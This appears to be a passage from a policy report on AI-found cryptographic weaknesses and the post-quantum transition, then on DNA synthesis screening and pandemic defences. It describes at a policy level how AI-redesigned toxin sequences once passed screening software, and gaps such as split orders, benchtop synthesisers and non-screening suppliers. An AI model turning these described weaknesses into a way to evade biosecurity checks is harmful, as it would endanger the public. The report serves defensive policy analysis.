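The panel knows the subject well, but some members have a stake in it. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design the methods behind both standards. Anthropic published its proofs, so others can check the panel's conclusion rather than rely only on its members' reputations. Cloudflare's researchers also judged that the attack would need hardware far beyond anything that exists.

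The papers caused alarm before anyone outside a small group had read them. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website on 29 November, which added to rumours that AI had broken the internet's encryption. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

### The government's warnings

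Two days later, on 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In an assessment that the NSA published on its website, the agencies said recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

The same day, the NSA separately told those who own, run or supply national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat".

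Both descriptions can be true, because a threat can be significant but years away, or immediate for a few valuable targets without being widespread. The NSA was also addressing people who may need to keep secrets for decades, while the joint statement was partly meant to reassure the public. But a reader could not tell from either document how long an ordinary bank had to act.

The agencies named no affected systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. That evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's advice to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", in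 a statement that appears in Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*. The companies gave no details of the discoveries either.

On 4 December, Google said that after 15 March, Chrome would show a full-page warning for websites whose certificates use P-256, a common elliptic curve. A *certificate* is a signed file used to verify a website's identity. Mozilla said it was also moving away from P-256 but gave no date. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that just over half of the certificates issued the previous month contained a P-256 key. Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

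On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the government had been referring to these findings, and that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies still did not name the affected methods, and the agencies have not publicly confirmed the companies' account. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

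### Who has to do what

| Who | Their part | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Find weaknesses and disclose them | OpenAI and Anthropic reported theirs to the US government |
| Government agencies | Assess the danger and advise | The NSA told national security systems to move faster |
| Standards bodies | Choose the replacement algorithms | NIST published ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA |
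| Software makers and cloud providers | Build the algorithms into products | Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 |
| Operators | Find old cryptography, then update or replace it | Federal agencies are working to deadlines |

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets the federal deadlines. Agencies must use post-quantum key establishment on designated high-value assets and high-impact systems by 31 December 2030, and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that a White House budget office memo calls for moving the remaining systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, depending on risk and product availability. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*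 says the order brought the whole federal deadline forward to 2030, but that date seems to apply only to key establishment on the most important systems.

The deadline is earlier for national security systems, whose new equipment must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. These federal deadlines would affect private hospitals and banks mainly through their suppliers, which will have to build post-quantum products for government customers. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but they have far more engineers than a hospital does.

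### Warning without detail

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing but could not share all the details. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*. This cautious advice covers almost all the older public-key cryptography on the internet, so it does not help an operator decide what to replace first.

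Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group has 200 systems with older cryptography and can replace four a month. If only 40 use the weakened method and the group knows which ones, it can replace them all in ten months. If it replaces systems in random order, it will on average have replaced only eight of the 40 by then. It may also have to do some work twice. Post-quantum certificates are not yet widely available, so a website that stops using P-256 will probably move to another older method first, without knowing whether that method is weakened too.

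The argument for secrecy is that publishing an attack would help criminals and spies before anyone could replace the cryptography. Finders can often keep an ordinary software flaw quiet for the few weeks until a patch is ready, but replacing cryptography takes years, and this secret may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same, and other developers' models may soon be able to do similar work. Someone could also steal the companies' findings. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but those safeguards will not apply to other companies' models.

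Officials could name the affected methods while keeping the attacks secret. Rivals would then know where to look and that there was something to find, which would help anyone who can set thousands of AI agents to work on the problem. But hints are already public. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites use, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Cryptographers suspected P-256 based on such clues. A foreign intelligence agency can make the same guess but a hospital technician probably cannot, so vagueness may hurt defenders more than the most capable attackers. The case for naming the methods grows stronger as more companies visibly abandon them.

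Operators can meanwhile set some priorities without knowing the secret. They can list where they use cryptography and stop buying equipment that will be hard to update. The NSA's checklist calls for both steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. They can also move web servers to TLS 1.3, which iTnews reports the agency recommends, and start with data that must stay private longest. An unpatched server is easier to attack than its encryption, and Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said general cyber resilience remained important for most users.

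### Are the replacements safe?

The NSA requires national security systems to use ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest security settings. Both are lattice-based, and Anthropic said its results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. An organisation might reasonably ask whether to wait for something better.

Waiting would leave RSA or elliptic curves in use, and a quantum computer could break either with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. At real key sizes, that attack is slower than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it has not made them easier to break. The review group added that Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. This is encouraging, but its value depends on how thoroughly the model searched. The group therefore asked AI companies to report which attacks they attempted,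 which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each, according to thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

In 2022 two researchers took an hour on a laptop to break SIDH, a post-quantum candidate that did not use lattices (Quanta Magazine, *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, 2022). Two years later, a researcher claimed to have discovered a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography, but reviewers found an error in its ninth step. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) concluded that systems should let their owners swap algorithms easily and, where possible, use several at once.

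A *hybrid* combines two methods, so that an attacker has to break both. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes the case for using ML-KEM without an elliptic-curve method beside it. The December warnings complicate the case for a hybrid, because the elliptic-curve half may be what the AI companies have weakened. Keeping that half still adds little overhead, and it would help if someone broke ML-KEM before anyone could break the curve. The hybrid would be only as strong as ML-KEM against an attacker who could already break the curve.

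Using two methods that both resist quantum computers would give better protection, but there are few to choose from. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, so Anthropic's attack does not affect it, but it only makes signatures, and its smallest standard signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. For key establishment, NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup in case lattices fail, and planned to finish the standard in 2027. The review group wants NIST to standardise more designs that rest on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

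## Defences against biological misuse

Once PHP's developers had released their repair, server operators could install it within minutes. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, and billions of people then waited months longer for a dose of any vaccine.

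Defenders have an advantage in biology that they lack in software, because a dangerous genetic design must be made into a physical molecule before it can do harm, whereas an attacker can use a working exploit over the internet at once. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls the making of DNA and RNA "a key choke point" for this reason. A company that sells custom DNA can stop misuse by refusing an order, whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

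### How a seller checks an order

*Synthesis screening* means checking what DNA or RNA a customer has ordered and who the customer is. It usually goes like this:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Regulators call a worrying match a *sequence of concern*.
2. The seller checks the customer's identity, institution and intended use.
3. An employee considers the sequence and the customer together.
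4. The seller fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and may report the customer to the authorities.

The third step needs a person because many matches come from legitimate orders. Dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives, and scientists who develop vaccines need parts of dangerous viruses. Suppose a university researcher orders the gene for one protein of such a virus. The software flags the order, a reviewer confirms that she works in a suitable laboratory, and the company ships the DNA. If the same order came from a month-old firm with no laboratory, the reviewer should refuse it.

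The databases also need constant updating. Guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommends that screening eventually cover every sequence known to make an organism harmful, not only those from organisms on official lists. AI makes screening harder, because new designs may resemble nothing in a database. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that scientists used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

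### Why careful sellers lose orders

Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that providers who skip screening "may win the order". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also says companies that avoid the cost have a market advantage, although it considers the cost modest.

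Suppose two companies can each make a gene for $90, and screening the order adds $5 (the numbers are invented). If both want a $5 profit, the company that screens charges $100 and the one that doesn't charges $95. Honest customers have little reason to pay more for the same gene, and dishonest customers also prefer the company that doesn't screen. The company that screens therefore loses revenue and may only have diverted the dangerous order to its rival. This makes screening a weakest-link problem, in which protection depends on the least careful company.

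Many large sellers screen anyway, under a common protocol drawn up by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. But the consortium cannot compel non-members to screen, and Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. He has a commercial interest, since a mandate would raise costs for his less careful rivals. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for the same thing, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A mandate would cost their companies little, because DNA sellers would bear most of the expense. These interests are a reason to read any bill closely, but they do not weaken the argument that voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage.

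### A weakness found and repaired

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, October 2025) reported that AI protein design had exposed a weakness in the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. Thousands of redesigned sequences had passed the checks. Before publication, the researchers worked with the industry to repair the software.

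The project began two years earlier, when Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that they and the biochemist David Baker tested four DNA companies' screening with AI-designed variants of a toxin, and nearly all the variants passed. At the workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who told them they probably should not distribute their paper.

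The team then shared its findings with more people, but not the public. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team worked with four DNA companies to test their screening methods and develop patches. The companies that make the software shipped the fixes before the paper appeared. The PHP embargo broke down within days of the planned release, but this one apparently held for about two years. It was easier to maintain because few organisations write screening software and the repair did not depend on the owners of millions of servers.

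In a second trial after the updates, the software caught 97% of the sequences that the researchers judged most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. That figure applies only to those sequences, and only to sellers that install the updates. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it will be harder to predict the danger of proteins that nobody has yet designed.

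A 3% miss rate is more worrying if a refused customer can quietly try another seller. But if sellers report refused orders, each attempt has a 97% chance of alerting the authorities, so reporting may protect people as much as refusal does.

Because publishing everything would have shown attackers what the old software missed, the team gave its sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. If reviewers approve, they sign an agreement on how they will use the material. Other developers of screening software can therefore test their products against it, but most readers cannot check the 97% figure themselves.

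### The rules in December 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It replaced an April 2024 framework under which sellers vouched for themselves, according to the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. President Trump had ordered the revision in May 2025, and it arrived 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

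The policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a service that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards and test suppliers with mock attacks. The health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

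The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A researcher who uses an unapproved supplier can lose her funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and her violation can count against her whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their purchasing. But the government is phasing the policy in, and the purchasing deadlines had not arrived by the end of November. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

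| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Phasing in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | Nobody yet |
| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act | European Commission proposal of December 2025 | Nobody yet |

None of these measures yet requires every company that sells DNA to screen its orders. In the United States, the two bills would come closest. S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for sellers. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the bill includes audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. If neither bill passes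 in this Congress, NTI hopes that sponsors will merge them early in the next.

The British guidance that sellers should check both orders and customers is not legally binding. The EU proposal would make screening a legal duty across the single market, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on a text, and companies would then need time to comply.

### What the rules miss

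The most obvious gap in the American policy is that it does not require suppliers to screen orders from private firms. A supplier that also serves universities may screen everyone anyway, but one that sells only to private firms has little reason to screen. Drew Endy of Stanford University nevertheless called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which relays reporting by the journal *Science*.

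Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but warned that a customer could split an order among several suppliers, each of which would see only a part and might find nothing wrong. Lowering the 50-nucleotide limit would help somewhat, but it would produce more false alarms for people to review, because very short sequences also occur in harmless genes.

Software can do better by looking at an order as a whole. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University built a tool that does this. On their test data, it reportedly separated safe orders from disguised ones without a false alarm. Real orders are more varied, and a supplier using the tool still cannot see what its competitors are selling. S. 3741 would support ways for suppliers to detect orders split among them without showing each other their customers' designs,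 which many drug companies regard as trade secrets.

*Benchtop synthesisers* are machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes how a 2023 executive order encouraged manufacturers to check who was buying the machines. But a check at the time of sale reveals little about who will use the machine five years later. The new policy requires machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require this.

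Foreign suppliers are even harder to reach. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that foreign companies would adopt American rules to keep access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also thinks that market access could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. This incentive would work on companies with many American customers, but a small supplier that sells only in its own region would lose nothing by ignoring American rules.

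Customs checks are a weak substitute for screening at the source. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. ChinaTalk therefore proposes adding synthesis screening to the agenda for AI talks between the US and China, since neither government has much reason to oppose it.

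In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out targets for their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030 they want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, about 72% of providers would catch a dangerous order. This would be good protection against customers who pick a provider at random, but not against those who know which providers to avoid.

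For that reason, Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", which would make it hard to tell which providers might let an order through. The government's public list of Adherent Suppliers undermines this ambiguity. Universities need the list to follow the rules, but it also makes it easier to find a company that does not screen. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of the conflict, because a supplier missing from the list could not legally sell.

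Even perfect screening would leave other routes open. Gronvall notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and some laboratories hold live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on such materials and on laboratories that run experiments for paying customers. They say they may give screening a lower priority if technical advances make it less reliable.

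### When a pathogen is already spreading

After an outbreak begins, AI companies and DNA sellers can do little to limit it. Governments, hospitals and building owners are responsible for the remaining defences.

The earliest of these defences is *pathogen surveillance*, looking for an outbreak before doctors notice unusual numbers of patients. Many countries test sewage, because infected people can shed traces of a pathogen before they feel ill. Most of these tests look for known pathogens. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect new pathogens, but it costs more and its results are harder to interpret.

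Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, officials who detect an outbreak 12 days sooner face an eighth as many infections. They lose that advantage if they then spend 12 days debating what the detection means.

Governments can stockpile vaccines and drugs, but a stockpile helps only against threats that somebody anticipated. The United States, for example, holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A government has to pay for this because hardly anyone else would buy a vaccine against a disease that no longer exists in nature. For unanticipated threats, governments can pay in advance for factories, trial networks and prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. If infections doubled every four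 days, a single infection could in principle become more than 33 million in that time (2²⁵), so other defences have to slow the spread.

Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air, work against almost any airborne pathogen, so a hospital can buy them before knowing which one it will face. In March 2020, US officials said that the national stockpile held about 12 million respirators and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1% of what they thought the country might need in a year of severe pandemic. A stockpile of reusable respirators would last much longer, because a worker can wear the same one for months and change only the filters. Nurses would need respirators, and so would staff at power stations and waterworks.

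Building owners can also clean indoor air with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light that kills germs. In 2021 the British government promised about 300,000 carbon dioxide monitors for schools in England, at a cost of £25 million, or about £83 each. The monitors help teachers decide when to open a window, because a high reading means that people are breathing air that others have exhaled. They do not clean the air themselves, and teachers may keep the windows shut in cold weather.

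A portable filter would be more expensive but more effective. If ventilation replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour and a filter cleans it another three times, the amount of virus in the air would settle 60% lower. This estimate ignores particles that drop to the floor or decay. If the filter costs £300, lasts five years and needs £90 a year for replacement parts and electricity, the school pays £150 a year, or £5 per pupil in a class of 30. Filters for 300,000 classrooms would cost £45 million a year. Infections would fall by less than 60%, because pupils also infect each other at close range and outside class.

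Landlords have less reason to buy such equipment than schools do, because their tenants would get most of the benefit. Building codes could require landlords to install it, as they did for fire safety, though mostly in new buildings.

### What to pay for first

Many of these defences would be worth having even without AI, because natural pandemics will still occur and cleaner air also reduces ordinary winter illness. In 2001, anthrax letters posted in the United States infected 22 people, killed five and led to 32,000 people taking preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory with access to live anthrax. If so, neither AI safeguards nor DNA screening would have stopped him, but antibiotics protected people who had been exposed. Gronvall considers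 screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

The argument for limiting access first is that prevention is cheaper and quicker. Refusing one order costs almost nothing compared with building vaccine factories and refitting buildings, which takes years. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines do not cover, or release it in several cities at once.

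An example with invented numbers helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose that a severe pandemic costs $5 trillion, and that each year there is a 3% chance of a natural one starting and a 1% chance of a deliberate one. Suppose also that screening lowers the chance of a deliberate pandemic to 0.7%, while a programme of surveillance, respirators and cleaner air reduces the damage from any pandemic by a fifth.

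| Programme | Cost per year | Expected benefit per year | Benefit if nobody would ever attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | $50 million | $15 billion | None |
| Surveillance, respirators and air | $5 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |

Screening prevents far more harm per dollar, but the larger programme prevents more harm in total. The larger programme also keeps most of its value if fears about AI prove exaggerated, so someone who doubts that AI will help attackers much, perhaps because of the trial in which novices gained little from it, can still support the programme. Screening is so cheap that it is worth funding even under pessimistic assumptions. If most refused customers found another supplier, and screening lowered the chance of an attack only from 1% to 0.99%, it would still be worth $500 million a year, ten times its cost.

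Governments have less reason to spend public money on restricting access to AI models than on restricting access to DNA. Restricting one model mainly delays misuse, and the delay is useful only if someone is already working on the defences that take longer to build. Developers also pay for most of their own safeguards, so a government can spend more on vaccines without taking money from those safeguards.

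Screening and pandemic defences compete for public money, but screening needs little of it. The sensible course is to fund screening fully now and start on the larger programme of pandemic defences without waiting for screening to work. The United States has not yet fully funded screening. The November policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy said it was uncertain whether the money would arrive, although NIST has to do much of the work in a short time.
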